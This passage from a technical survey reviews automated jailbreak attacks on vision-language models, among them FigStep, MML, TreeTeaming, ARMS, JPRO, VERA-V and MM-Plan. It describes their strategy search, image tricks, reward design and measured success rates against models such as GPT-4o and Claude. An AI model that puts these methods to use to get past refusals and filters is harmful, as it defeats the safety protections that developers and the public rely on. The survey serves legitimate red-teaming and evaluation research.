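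Before crediting these losses to visual reasoning, one has to deal with a complication. By default MM-Plan also renders its last request as a typographic image, in the manner of FigStep, so an attack in which the image is supposed to be the basis ends with a wrapper. An appendix reports what happens when the last request is plain text and the image operations remain:

| Last request | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
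|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 53.1% | 41.3% |
| Typographic image | 54.4% | 46.3% |

The typographic image adds 1.3 percentage points to the attack's success rate on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is less than the spread between three training runs of the same system (53.8 to 55.6%). On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it adds 5.0 points, which is much larger than the spread for that model and probably a real effect. In both cases the image accounts for only a small part of the attack's success.

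The larger losses in the ablation show the value of controlling what the victim sees and when, but they still don't measure visual reasoning directly, because the victim receives a picture whether or not the attacker can edit it. Zhang and colleagues explain that many VLMs screen incoming images, and that cropping and masking let the attacker reveal a suspicious picture piece by piece. The operations therefore mainly help the attacker get past the defences. If the researchers took the operations away from a planner already trained to use them, part of the loss may also come from plans that no longer made sense. The scoring rule is a better reason to think that the victim reasons about the image, since a reply counts only if it gives specific instructions derived from what the picture shows.

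### Changing the picture and keeping the request

Most attacks don't meet the three conditions, and for those the useful experiment is to hold the request fixed and vary the image. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud et al., 2026) did this with 313 harmful requests. GPT-4o complied with 1.3% of them as text alone, none when a harmless, unrelated image was added, and 28.4% with images from CS-DJ, an attack that splits a request into parts and shows them among distracting pictures.

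Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *MMJailBench* with requests that already used common jailbreak wordings. The attack success rate was 34.8% without an image. Blank, noise and nature images raised it by 0.7 to 2.2 points, while images relevant to the request raised it by 8.5 to 13.0 points. Pictures of authorisation documents raised it the most, so apparent permission may weaken refusals. Wording mattered much more than any picture, as success rates for the most and least effective ways of framing the same request differed by over 40 points.

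It is harder to say which property of a picture matters. Chen and colleagues took composite images containing scenes generated for each request and swapped the scenes between requests, which left the layout and the amount of visual detail almost unchanged. The ASR fell by 11.9 points on Qwen3-VL-8B but did not change significantly on the four other models in the main test. Relevant scenes may help an attack, or an unrelated harmful scene may itself make the model more likely to refuse. Chen and colleagues did not test harmless generated scenes, the control that would distinguish between these explanations. They also found that two versions of CS-DJ with different padding and borders scored 60% and 41% on Gemma-3-4B. This is a single run, but the gap is larger than the effect of swapping scenes, and few researchers are likely to report details such as border width.

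In some attacks the picture is little more than a background. *Cross-Modal Obfuscation for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) hides clues to a forbidden word in an image for the victim model to reassemble. On GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, the attack worked about as well with a blank image as with a relevant one, and unrelated photographs did better than relevant ones in three of four categories. With only about 30 requests per category, the ranking of image types is uncertain, but the attack's success evidently came mostly from the clues. *VRSA* (2025), which tells a harmful story through a sequence of generated pictures with written explanations, also depends heavily on its text. Against GPT-4o, removing the explanations lowered ASR steeply, more than removing the pictures did.

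*PRISM* (2025) divides the content between a sequence of images and a text prompt, so the two parts depend on each other, unlike in IDEATOR. On Qwen2-VL-7B, its ASR was 91% with both, 32% with text alone and 17% with images alone. This doesn't show that the harm depends on the images in the sense of Visual Exclusivity, because a written description of each picture might work just as well.

FigStep showed that rendering a request as an image was a reliable way around refusals in the open models of 2023, but newer results conflict. Wang and colleagues sent the same instructions to 16 models as plain text and as rendered text, and found a lower average ASR for the rendered version (40.6% against 50.7%). *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) found that rendering raised the ASR of its own attack on open models, and concludes that it helps by avoiding the stronger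 safety training that applies to direct text. The effect also seems to depend heavily on the victim model. In tests by Chen and colleagues, FigStep scored 0% on GPT-4o and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 73% on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, an open reasoning model.

### The same attack in words and in pictures

A stricter comparison gives each visual attack a counterpart in text. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, May 2026) does this for four attacks on six models. One attack encodes the request in symbols and supplies a key, and its text version uses nonsense words with a key. Two others remove a harmful object or a harmful word from a picture and let the surroundings suggest what was there. Their text versions use sentences with a substituted word. The last attack uses picture puzzles whose answers are the missing words of the request,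 and its text version uses written riddles.

The table lists the ASR for text first and for images second. A goal counts as a success if any of five attempts worked. For the riddles, it counts if any combination of puzzles worked. Both replacement attacks share one text version.

| Victim | Cipher | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9% | 8.1 / 4.1% | 8.1 / 12.9% | 39.6 / 13.8% |
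| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5% | 58.8 / 52.0% | 58.8 / 32.8% | 67.9 / 52.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2% | 16.9 / 11.5% | 16.9 / 14.4% | 24.5 / 13.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2% | 29.5 / 35.6% | 29.5 / 51.5% | 51.6 / 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4% | 39.0 / 41.1% | 39.0 / 58.1% | 62.3 / 38.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5% | 19.0 / 45.6% | 19.0 / 48.6% | not given / 6.3% |

Azulay and colleagues conclude that safety training on text doesn't automatically carry over to harmful intent conveyed in pictures. Some results support this strongly, such as those for the cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 and both replacement attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the visual version did better in only 11 of the 23 comparisons, and of the gaps larger than ten points, five favour images and six favour text. The results fit a narrower claim, that certain models are weak against certain visual formats. A tester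 who tried only one format could easily conclude that images are the main danger for a model, or that they pose no danger at all.

All four attacks are wrappers by the definition above, though the last three are elaborate. In each, the victim model has to recover a few missing words from the picture, after which the request is ordinary text.

### When a low score means weak vision

An attack that hides a request in an image works only if the victim model can recover the request. If it can't, it will give a useless reply. The judge will record a failed attack, just as it would for a refusal, so the attack success rate will make a weak model look safe.

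The clearest example involves MML, an attack that mirrors or rotates a typographic image and asks the victim model to restore it before answering. *TreeTeaming* (Li, Li and Shao, 2026) compared MML with its own strategy-searching system on 500 harmful questions, with five attempts each. MML scored 97.8% on GPT-4o and 0% on LLaVA-1.5, a much weaker open model from 2023. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to weaker VLMs lacking the visual ability to restore the image. FigStep, which leaves the text upright, scored higher on LLaVA-1.5 (42.2%) than on GPT-4o (3.4%).

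The results without an attack confirm this reading. LLaVA-1.5 answered 15% of the plain requests, so MML lowered its ASR. Better refusals can't easily explain why a model would answer a harmful question asked directly but give no harmful answer when the question is disguised. An attack that scores below the no-attack baseline is a sign that the victim failed to interpret it, and the comparison takes almost no extra work.

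A judge can also label misunderstandings separately from refusals, as Azulay and colleagues did. For the riddles on Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of misunderstood replies rose from 25% with text to 60% with pictures, while compliance fell from 40% to 14%. The visual riddles therefore seemed weaker mostly because the model failed to solve them. With the cipher, the same model refused 95% of the text attempts but only 46% of the visual ones. It misunderstood 37% of the visual attempts and fully complied with 13.5%. Leaving out the misunderstood replies raises the visual compliance rate to $13.5/62.8 = 21.5\%$, compared with 3.9% for text.

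Wang and colleagues build this correction into a measure they call conditional ASR:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{\text{successes}}{\text{all attempts} - \text{misread attempts}}.$$

After correcting for misread inputs, the rate was 42.3% for rendered instructions and 50.9% for plain text. Misreading therefore explains less than two points of the ten-point gap described above, and the rest must have another cause. The correction is limited because nobody knows whether a model would have complied with the requests it misread or recognised and refused them.

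A capable model may be able to read a disguised request even when the attack scores near zero. Chen and colleagues found that two versions of MML scored at most 2% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Li and colleagues had measured 60.4% on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer model is unlikely to have lost the ability to read transformed text, so stronger refusals or a separate filter seem more plausible explanations. However, the two studies used different requests and judges, and Chen and colleagues didn't establish the cause. Sending a harmless request in the same disguise would show whether the model can decode it.

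Azulay and colleagues warn that protection due to weak vision may disappear as models improve. This can happen quickly. In the *TreeTeaming* comparison, MML's ASR rose across three generations of similarly sized Qwen models, from 1.8% on Qwen-VL-7B to 24.8% on Qwen2-VL-7B and 50.6% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It then fell to 44.2% on Qwen3-VL-8B, which also answered far fewer plain requests than its predecessor (1.2% against 10.4%), so better refusals may have begun to offset better vision.

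## Searching over strategies instead of rewording one

A tester who used only MML would conclude that GPT-4o was easy to jailbreak and that LLaVA-1.5 was safe. Rewording the prompt wouldn't correct the mistake about LLaVA-1.5, because that model can't decode the picture. The tester needs a different strategy, which is a general way of attacking that many different prompts can carry out.

The difference can be written down. Let $x$ be an image-text pair, $h$ the harmfulness of the victim's reply, and $X(s, G)$ the set of pairs that apply strategy $s$ to goal $G$. Refinement keeps $s$ fixed and looks for the best pair, while strategy search also varies $s$ within a set $S$:

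$$\max_{x \in X(s, G)} h(M_V(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \max_{s \in S}\ \max_{x \in X(s, G)} h(M_V(x)).$$

If $S$ includes the first search's strategy, the second search can't do worse than the first when attempts are unlimited. It can do worse when attempts are limited, because each attempt at a new strategy leaves one fewer for improving a strategy that nearly works. Researchers may write a library of strategies for $S$ in advance, or the attacker may add strategies to it.

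IDEATOR falls between the two. Its attacker can change its approach in any round, but the system keeps no list of strategies, so a fresh start may repeat an idea that an earlier start exhausted.

### How far one strategy can go

*TRUST-VLM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example of refinement within one strategy. For each of six categories of harm, a language model reads eight worked examples, picks a harmful activity, and writes an image caption and two short hints. A program inserts the hints into a text template. If the target model's reply is harmless, a classifier assigns it to a type, such as a refusal or a deflection, and a lookup table gives the advice for that type, which guides the next version. Each new version changes the hints and the picture but keeps the same template.

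TRUST-VLM's tests succeeded 95% of the time on LLaVA-1.5-13B and 82% of the time on GPT-4o. These rates are high for a single template, but they aren't directly comparable with those of attackers that have to work through a fixed list of goals, because TRUST-VLM chooses the harmful activities itself.

Liao, Lochab and Zhang (2026), in *VERA-V*, took refinement further by changing the attacker's weights. For each goal, a small language model writes a text prompt, which a program renders as an image, and an image prompt for a diffusion model. Both pictures go into a fixed layout among unrelated ones, always with the same written instruction. Write $z$ for such a pair of prompts. The attacker learns a probability distribution $q$ over pairs by maximising

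$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(y^* \mid z) + \log P(z) - \log q(z)\big],$$

where $y^*$ is a harmful reply. The first term rewards success, the second favours plausible prompts, and the third discourages the attacker from concentrating on a few of them. Perez and colleagues had run into that last problem in 2022, when their reinforcement-learning attacker kept repeating one trick. Because a black-box attacker can't observe the victim's probabilities, a judge's score replaces the first term.

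VERA-V had an attack success rate of 67.75% on GPT-4o, while the best of three fixed attacks reached 14%. Comparing the attacker with its untrained version is more informative, because it separates the effect of learning from the effect of repeated tries. On 50 goals against GPT-4o-mini, the trained attacker succeeded on 66% and the untrained one on 8%, even though the untrained one produced at least as many prompts. This is much stronger evidence that feedback helps than IDEATOR's results, in which fresh starts did about as well as revisions. It also shows that an attacker can improve a great deal without changing its basic strategy.

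### A tree that grows

TreeTeaming (Li et al., March 2026) generates its own strategies and arranges them in a tree. The root is the aim of getting unsafe content from the victim model, the branches are broad categories such as impersonating an authority, and the leaves are strategies specific enough to carry out. Each leaf records its attack success rate, how often the system has refined it, and the most common reason it fails.

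A language model called the orchestrator manages the tree. Starting from a single worked example, it writes three to six strategies in one to three categories. The system tries each strategy on 50 randomly chosen questions. In every later round, the orchestrator either improves one strategy or adds one:

1. It ranks the strategies by ASR.
2. It takes the highest-ranked strategy that is above a threshold and that it has refined fewer than twice. It rewrites the description to address the main cause of failure, and the system tests the new version.
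3. If no strategy qualifies, it reads the whole tree and writes a new strategy, which it places in an existing category or a new one.

The threshold depends on $N$, the number of strategies so far, with a maximum of 15:

$$\tau(N) = \max\left\{0.4\left(1 - \frac{N}{15}\right),\ 0.1\right\}.$$

| Strategies so far | ASR needed for refinement |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 32% |
| 6 | above 24% |
| 9 | above 16% |
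| 12 or more | above 10% |

Early on, the orchestrator refines only strategies that do fairly well, so it mostly adds new ones. Later, it refines weaker strategies too. For example, if the best of six strategies has an ASR of 20%, the orchestrator writes a seventh. If the tree had nine strategies, it would refine that best one instead.

The rule is less precise than it looks because, with 50 questions, an ASR near 24% has a standard error of about six points, so a strategy can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. A rewritten strategy also replaces the old one even if it performs worse. But the threshold may not matter much, since doubling its starting value from 0.4 to 0.8 lowered the final ASR on Gemma-3-27B only slightly, from 92.0% to 89.6%.

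### From a strategy to an image-text pair

A second language model, the actuator, turns each strategy into an attack. It has 11 image tools, which rotate or distort pictures, change their colours, combine them, generate new ones or edit existing ones. The actuator plans a sequence of tool calls and writes the accompanying text. IDEATOR could only describe a picture and relied on the diffusion model to draw it correctly, whereas this actuator can build one in several steps.

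The image and text may still not match the strategy, so a small VLM compares them with the strategy's description to decide whether they carry it out faithfully. Without this check, an unrelated success could count in a strategy's favor, or a failed attack could count against a strategy it never properly tested.

Adding the checker raised the ASR on GPT-4o from 78.8% to 87.6%, which Li and colleagues attribute to better attacks. But the off-target pairs had succeeded only 14.6% of the time, so leaving them out of the count would explain the whole rise if they made up just 12% of all pairs. The checker also misses many off-target pairs. In a sample of 200 pairs, it passed 170 of the 173 that a human annotator considered faithful, but rejected only 12 of the 27 considered off-target.

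TreeTeaming uses failed attacks at two levels. When an attack fails, a language model classifies the victim's reply, for instance as a direct refusal or as an answer that isn't harmful enough. The actuator uses that label to revise the attack, up to five times. This first loop is much like the revision in IDEATOR and TRUST-VLM. The second loop combines the failure records for a whole strategy and passes the most common cause to the orchestrator. If the same refusal recurs across dozens of questions, that suggests the strategy itself needs to change, whereas a single refusal may only call for different wording.

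### What the tree achieved

Li and colleagues tested TreeTeaming on 12 victim models with 500 questions from SafeBench, the question set released with FigStep. Its ASR averaged 89.48%, and it was the most successful method on every victim except GPT-4o. On MM-SafetyBench's 1,680 questions, its ASRs against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were within three percentage points of those on SafeBench. Both models date from 2024 and were old by 2026.

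A comparison with MML shows where the search helped most:

| Victim | MML | TreeTeaming |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.6% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.2% | 78.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.6% | 76.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.4% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.8% | 87.6% |

TreeTeaming's advantage is largest on weaker models, many of which can't decode MML's images. On the last three victims, MML's single hand-designed trick came close to or beat the whole search, which could try up to 15 strategies with several revisions each. MML rotates or mirrors its images, and TreeTeaming's actuator had tools for both, so the search could have built something like the most effective known attack on GPT-4o. It either didn't find that attack or didn't use it as well. TreeTeaming is better described as reliable across victims than as the strongest attack on any one of them.

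To test whether the tree itself was useful, Li and colleagues replaced it with a flat list. The orchestrator still read all the existing strategies before writing a new one, but no longer sorted them into categories. The limits of 15 strategies and five revisions stayed the same.

| Victim | Tree | Flat list |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.0% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 96.4% | 94.8% |

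The difference on GPT-4o is much too large to come from the choice of questions. It could still be partly due to luck in the search, because each run produces only 15 strategies and one good one can raise the result for hundreds of questions. Running each version several times would settle this. The small difference on Qwen2.5-VL-32B is unsurprising, since almost any set of strategies seems to be enough for that model.

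This test supports organising strategies into categories, but it doesn't show that inventing strategies is worthwhile, because both versions invent them. One could test that by filling the 15 places with published strategies and leaving the rest of the system unchanged.

### A library with a memory

*ARMS* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a library of attacks instead. Its agent, ARMs, is a GPT-4o model that can call 17 attacks as tools, 11 of which the team designed. The attacks include hiding a request in an innocent-looking document, rendering it as a diagram, spreading it over several turns, interfering with the victim model's reasoning and distorting the image. At each step, the agent either applies an attack to the current image-text pair or sends the pair to the victim. A judge's score guides the next step, up to a limit of 30 steps. The agent can therefore apply one attack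 to the output of another, producing combinations that are not in the library.

ARMs also stores what worked on earlier goals. Its memory is a grid with one row for each category of risk and one column for each strategy. Each cell holds a single past attempt, and a new attempt replaces it only if the judge scores the new one as more harmful. This prevents a successful strategy from filling the memory with near-copies.

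The agent uses an epsilon-greedy rule to decide when to consult the memory. In the usual version of this rule, a program tries a random option with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise picks the best option found so far. In ARMs, exploring means working on a goal without the memory. Otherwise, the agent receives the three stored attempts that are most similar to the current goal. For the $i$-th goal,

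$$\varepsilon_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,e^{-(i-1)}.$$

The agent always explores, meaning it works without the memory, on the first goal. The probability of exploring falls to 43% on the second goal, 22% on the third and nearly 10% by the sixth. In a run of 60 goals, the agent would explore on only about seven, so most of the variety has to come from the grid.

Chen and colleagues tested the memory on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score was 89.4% without stored examples, 95.2% with three and 85.6% with seven. In another test, they kept $\varepsilon$ at 1 throughout, so the agent again never consulted the memory, and the score was 86.0%. The two versions without memory should be equivalent, so the 3.4-point gap between them roughly indicates how much results vary between runs. A few examples probably help, but the gain of six to nine points is only about two or three times that variation.

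The main experiment used five victim models and six sets of goals. The table shows two of the sets and lists the best of the five competing methods first.

| Victim | StrongReject (mean score) | FINRA (share of goals) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.7 / 93.3% | 38.8 / 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.1 / 95.2% | 75.0 / 95.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.5 / 79.8% | 33.8 / 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.5 / 93.1% | 71.3 / 93.8% |
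| InternVL3-38B | 82.7 / 98.5% | 97.5 / 100.0% |

*ARMS* calls all these figures attack success rates, but those for StrongReject, a public set of harmful requests, are average harmfulness scores. A score of 80% could mean that four in five replies were fully harmful, or that every reply was mostly harmful. The figures for FINRA, which covers financial misconduct, are true success rates that count a reply only if it gets the highest mark on a five-point scale. ARMs scored highest on both sets against every victim model, by a wide margin against Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model.

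### Combining strategies that already exist

*JPRO* (Zhou, Bai and colleagues, 2025) splits the attacker's work among four agents. A planner combines tactics from a library of nine to produce five plans per goal. An attacker follows each plan in a conversation with the victim, a modifier corrects images that don't match the plan, and a verifier scores the replies for harm and relevance. On 2,000 questions, JPRO had an attack success rate of 60.95% on GPT-4o, compared with 51.35% for IDEATOR using the same attacker model.

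Removing the verifier's guidance lowered JPRO's ASR to 50.35%, about the same as IDEATOR's. The verifier's feedback therefore seems to contribute at least as much to JPRO's advantage as its library of tactics does.

More search within the library soon stopped helping. Raising the number of plans from five to seven and the number of rounds from seven to eight added less than one point. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the set of tactics is limited and partly because the victim refuses some requests under any attack. They also offer a proof that JPRO would reach the highest possible ASR with unlimited plans and rounds, but the proof assumes that an unlimited search would generate every attack that works. That assumption may not hold, because a planner could keep recombining the same nine tactics without ever producing a new one.

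*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, August 2026) breaks published attacks down into 30 basic strategies. The strategies fall into three layers, which cover how the input is organised, how it presents the request's purpose, and how it encodes individual characters or pixels. Each layer has five strategies for text and five for images. A planner picks one strategy from each of these six groups, which allows $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations. General-purpose models then write the text and draw the picture. Because the same models carry out every combination, nobody has to program each attack separately.

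With at most ten queries per goal, this method succeeded on 97.71% of 350 goals against GPT-5 (August 2025), compared with 64.57% for IDEATOR. It needed 1.9 queries on average. Most of its success came from the text, since text strategies alone reached 94% on a subset of 50 goals.

Zhao and colleagues name TreeTeaming as a baseline but give no results for it, so there is no direct comparison between combining old strategies and inventing new ones. Still, their method reached a very high ASR on a newer model without inventing any basic strategy. Inventing strategies may be unnecessary if the aim is only to find a working attack for each goal.

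### When a new strategy is an old one renamed

A language model can easily give an old trick a new name. It may also have learned about published jailbreaks in training, so a strategy that seems new could be one it is recalling. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with flat lists of strategies, which they call strategy collapse, where many entries are superficial variations of the same approach. They argue that a tree prevents this because its branches have to pursue different ideas.

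But no part of TreeTeaming enforces that difference. The orchestrator is prompted to write something new and also chooses where it belongs. The consistency checker compares each attack with its own strategy but does not compare strategies with each other. Li and colleagues' measure of strategy diversity uses only text, as they acknowledge, so it can count two differently worded descriptions of the same trick as distinct. They also show that attacks from different strategies form separate clusters when compared by text and image. This is evidence that the inputs differ, but those inputs could still exploit the same weakness in the victim.

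One of TreeTeaming's most effective discoveries, "Attention Diversion", distracts the victim model with something harmless. Adding a harmless object to FigStep's images raised the ASR from 3.4% to 87.5% on GPT-4o and from zero to 51.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The basic idea was not new. CS-DJ already relied on distracting pictures, and JPRO's library included a distraction tactic. But CS-DJ had reached only 65.9% and 31.3% on the same two models, so the search had found a much more effective version of a known idea. That is useful to a developer, even if it doesn't deserve a new name.

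A better test of novelty is whether a strategy succeeds where the known ones fail. Chen and colleagues come close to this test with ARMs. They applied every attack in the library to each StrongReject request against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept the highest score. These highest scores averaged 84.0%, while ARMs reached 95.2%. Combining and revising attacks therefore worked better than picking the best single attack for each request, though some of the difference may come from the agent's larger number of tries. The best competing method reached only 72.1%, well below 84.0%, so much of ARMs' success comes from having many different attacks available.

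Another test is to block known strategies and see which attacks still succeed. Zhou and colleagues gave a GPT-4o filter descriptions of four of JPRO's tactics and told it to reject them. JPRO's HarmBench ASR against GPT-4o fell from 65.5% to 27.5%. About 30% of the attacks that still succeeded under this kind of defence combined several tactics. If that share holds for GPT-4o, combinations account for roughly eight of the remaining 27.5 points. The filter must have missed the rest for another reason, such as failing to recognise a tactic it had been told about.

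Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the victim model, InternVL3-38B, on a mixture of ordinary data and attacks that ARMs had found, each paired with a reasoned refusal, and then attacked it again. For goals based on the EU AI Act, the ASR of SI-Attack, which shuffles the parts of a text and image, fell from 67.7% to zero. That of X-Teaming, a multi-turn text attack, fell from 50.8% to 3.1%. The ASR of ARMs fell from 87.7% to 29.2%, so it could still find attacks that the training had not protected against. Some of these may be old strategies in new wording, but a developer who tested only the fixed attack would have missed these failures.

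## Training the attacker, and which models can play the part

Most of the attackers described so far keep their weights fixed, though VERA-V does not. Training an attacker on many goals lets it use what it learned from thousands of earlier attempts in a single attempt at a new goal.

### Arondight and the reward for variety

*Arondight* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) was an early effort to train an attacker against VLMs. GPT-4 produces harmful pictures from a general template, while a language model guided by a reinforcement-learning agent writes the text. A program pairs pictures and texts at random and sends each pair to the victim model. A detector scores the reply for toxicity, and the score goes back to the agent, so training improves the text but not the pictures.

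The agent's objective builds on one that researchers had already used for text models:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\phi(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the attacker and $\phi(y)$ is the toxicity of the victim's reply $y$. The second term penalises the attacker for drifting from $\pi_{ref}$, the model it started as. Liu and colleagues added rewards for varied wording and for prompts unlike earlier ones, to keep the attacker from repeating one successful trick. They also rewarded text that fits the picture.

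Arondight had an average attack success rate of 84.5% on GPT-4 across 14 prohibited scenarios, and 98% for political lobbying. These figures are hard to check. Arondight's code and test cases weren't public when Li and colleagues compared TreeTeaming with earlier systems, so they could only copy its published result for the one victim model that both studies had tested (58.36% on Qwen-VL).

### Learning from a group of attempts

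MM-Plan and MAMJ, two trained attackers from 2026, both use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that came from work on mathematical reasoning. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, the judge gives each one a reward, and training compares each attempt with the others in its group. If $K$ attempts earn rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of attempt $k$ is

$$\hat{A}_k = \frac{R_k - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_K)}.$$

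Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose four attempts earn 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. The update makes the fourth attempt more likely and the other three less likely, with the strongest push against the first. A limit on the size of each change and a penalty for drifting from the original model reduce the influence of any one lucky attempt.

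Only the differences within the group count. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.10 would give the same advantages, so an attacker can learn from four failures if some came closer than others. But small errors by the judge can have large effects when all four attempts are about equally bad. If the four rewards are identical, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group.

GRPO is convenient for red teaming because it needs only a list of goals, access to the victim model and a judge. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, also trains a second network to predict rewards. Preference-based methods need pairs of better and worse attacks, and successful attacks on well-defended VLMs are scarce.

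### A whole conversation planned in one pass

Zhang and colleagues designed MM-Plan for Visual Exclusivity, the kind of harm that depends on reasoning about an image. The planner is Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM. Given the image and the goal, it plans the whole conversation in one pass, including its role, the background it will give, and the message and image operation for each turn. A program then carries out the plan exactly as written.

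The planner therefore never receives the victim's replies during an attack and gets feedback only through training. IDEATOR's attacker, by contrast, receives every reply but retains nothing when it starts over.

Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker working turn by turn tends to prefer messages that produce immediate results, while the early turns of a good plan may produce none by themselves. They also argue that planning takes fewer exchanges. Trying $K$ options at each of $N$ turns leads to $K^N$ conversations, which is over a million for four options and ten turns, whereas four complete plans need at most 40 exchanges. The second argument is weaker, because a turn-by-turn attacker can also learn from four complete conversations, using the same 40 exchanges.

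The reward for a plan is

$$R = \mathbb{I}_{valid}\,(r_{succ} + r_{prog} - 0.1\, r_{turn} - 0.5\, r_{goal}).$$

- $\mathbb{I}_{valid}$ is 0 if the program can't read the plan, and 1 otherwise.
- $r_{succ}$ is the judge's grade for how far the conversation achieved the goal, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- $r_{prog}$ is the average grade for how much each turn advanced towards the goal, on the same scale.
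- $r_{turn}$ is the share of the ten permitted turns that the plan used.
- $r_{goal}$ is 1 if the conversation drifted away from the goal entirely, and 0 otherwise.

A plan that uses all ten turns loses only 0.1 in reward, which does little to discourage long conversations. The trained planner still averaged only three or four turns against open models and five to eight against commercial ones.

Zhang and colleagues split the 440 items in VE-Safety into 80 for training, 40 for validation and 320 for testing. They went through the training items ten times and sampled four plans for each. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the test items. The fourth column shows the best result from four competing attacks, two single-turn and two multi-turn.

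| Victim | Plain request | Untrained planner | Best competing attack | MM-Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9% | 22.5% | 33.8% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 9.4% | 14.4% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7% | 11.9% | 15.9% | 43.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.7% | 8.1% | 15.0% | 27.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 24.4% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 3.1% | 13.8% |

MM-Plan succeeded on about 44 items against GPT-5, which was released in August 2025, while the best competing attack succeeded on about ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more vulnerable than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer models are not always harder to attack.

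The planner doesn't seem to have memorised its training goals. In 106 of the test items, the written goal also appeared in training, but with a different image. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack success rate was 48.1% for these items and 45.3% for the 214 items with new goals.

The most informative comparison is with the untrained planner, the same model writing plans in the same format. Both versions executed one plan per test item, so repeated tries can't explain the rise from 9.7% to 46.3%. But training had already used $10 \times 80 \times 4 = 3{,}200$ plans, or ten for every test item. An untrained planner with eleven tries per item would use as many plans in total, and would surely do better than 9.7%.

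Zhang and colleagues had the untrained planner write 16 plans for each item and execute the one with the highest score, which raised its ASR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 15.9%. The victim apparently received only that one plan, so this measures the benefit of choosing between plans rather than of making more attempts. A trained planner can also attack new items without further training, which spreads the training cost over more attacks. Querying GPT-5 during training cost only about $30, which fits 3,200 plans at roughly one cent each, though the training also took eight high-end GPUs.

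### Why all-or-nothing rewards can fail

To find out which parts of the reward mattered, Zhang and colleagues trained the planner with simpler versions of it.

| Reward | Qwen3-VL-8B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.5% | 9.7% |
| Success or failure only | 30.6% | 10.3% |
| Graded success | 38.8% | 25.3% |
| Graded success and penalty for drifting | 42.5% | 30.6% |
| Graded success and progress | 47.5% | 35.6% |
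| All terms | 54.4% | 46.3% |

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, training gained two test items out of 320 on Claude. The arithmetic of GRPO suggests why. A group of four attempts is useful only if it contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1 - p^4 - (1-p)^4.$$

At the untrained planner's success rates, that comes to 64% for Qwen3-VL-8B, about a third for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and under 4% for GPT-5. On GPT-5, fewer than three of the 80 training goals would produce a useful group in each pass. Even these figures are too high, because goals differ in difficulty. If all the successes come from a few easy goals that work every time, no group contains both successes and failures, and the attacker learns nothing.

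Graded rewards avoid this problem because four failures seldom get exactly the same grade. The other terms provide more information about failed plans. On Claude, adding the penalty for drifting gained 5.3 points and adding the progress term gained 10.3, but adding both gained 21.0. The two terms probably work together, since the progress term rewards movement towards the goal and the penalty stops the planner from settling into harmless conversation. Some of the extra gain could also be luck. Although three training runs of the full version differed by less than two points, Zhang and colleagues found that training without the progress term was unstable and often ended with the planner repeating the same prompt.

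Graded rewards aren't always better, however. Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, used PPO to train a small network that chooses between five ways of rewriting a prompt. Their graded reward was the similarity between the victim's replies and sample harmful replies. The all-or-nothing version paid 1 if the similarity was above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. They tested both on four small text models:

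| Victim | No attack | All-or-nothing reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% | 32.4% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% | 63.1% | 46.4% |
| Tiny Aya | 38.8% | 59.2% | 49.4% |

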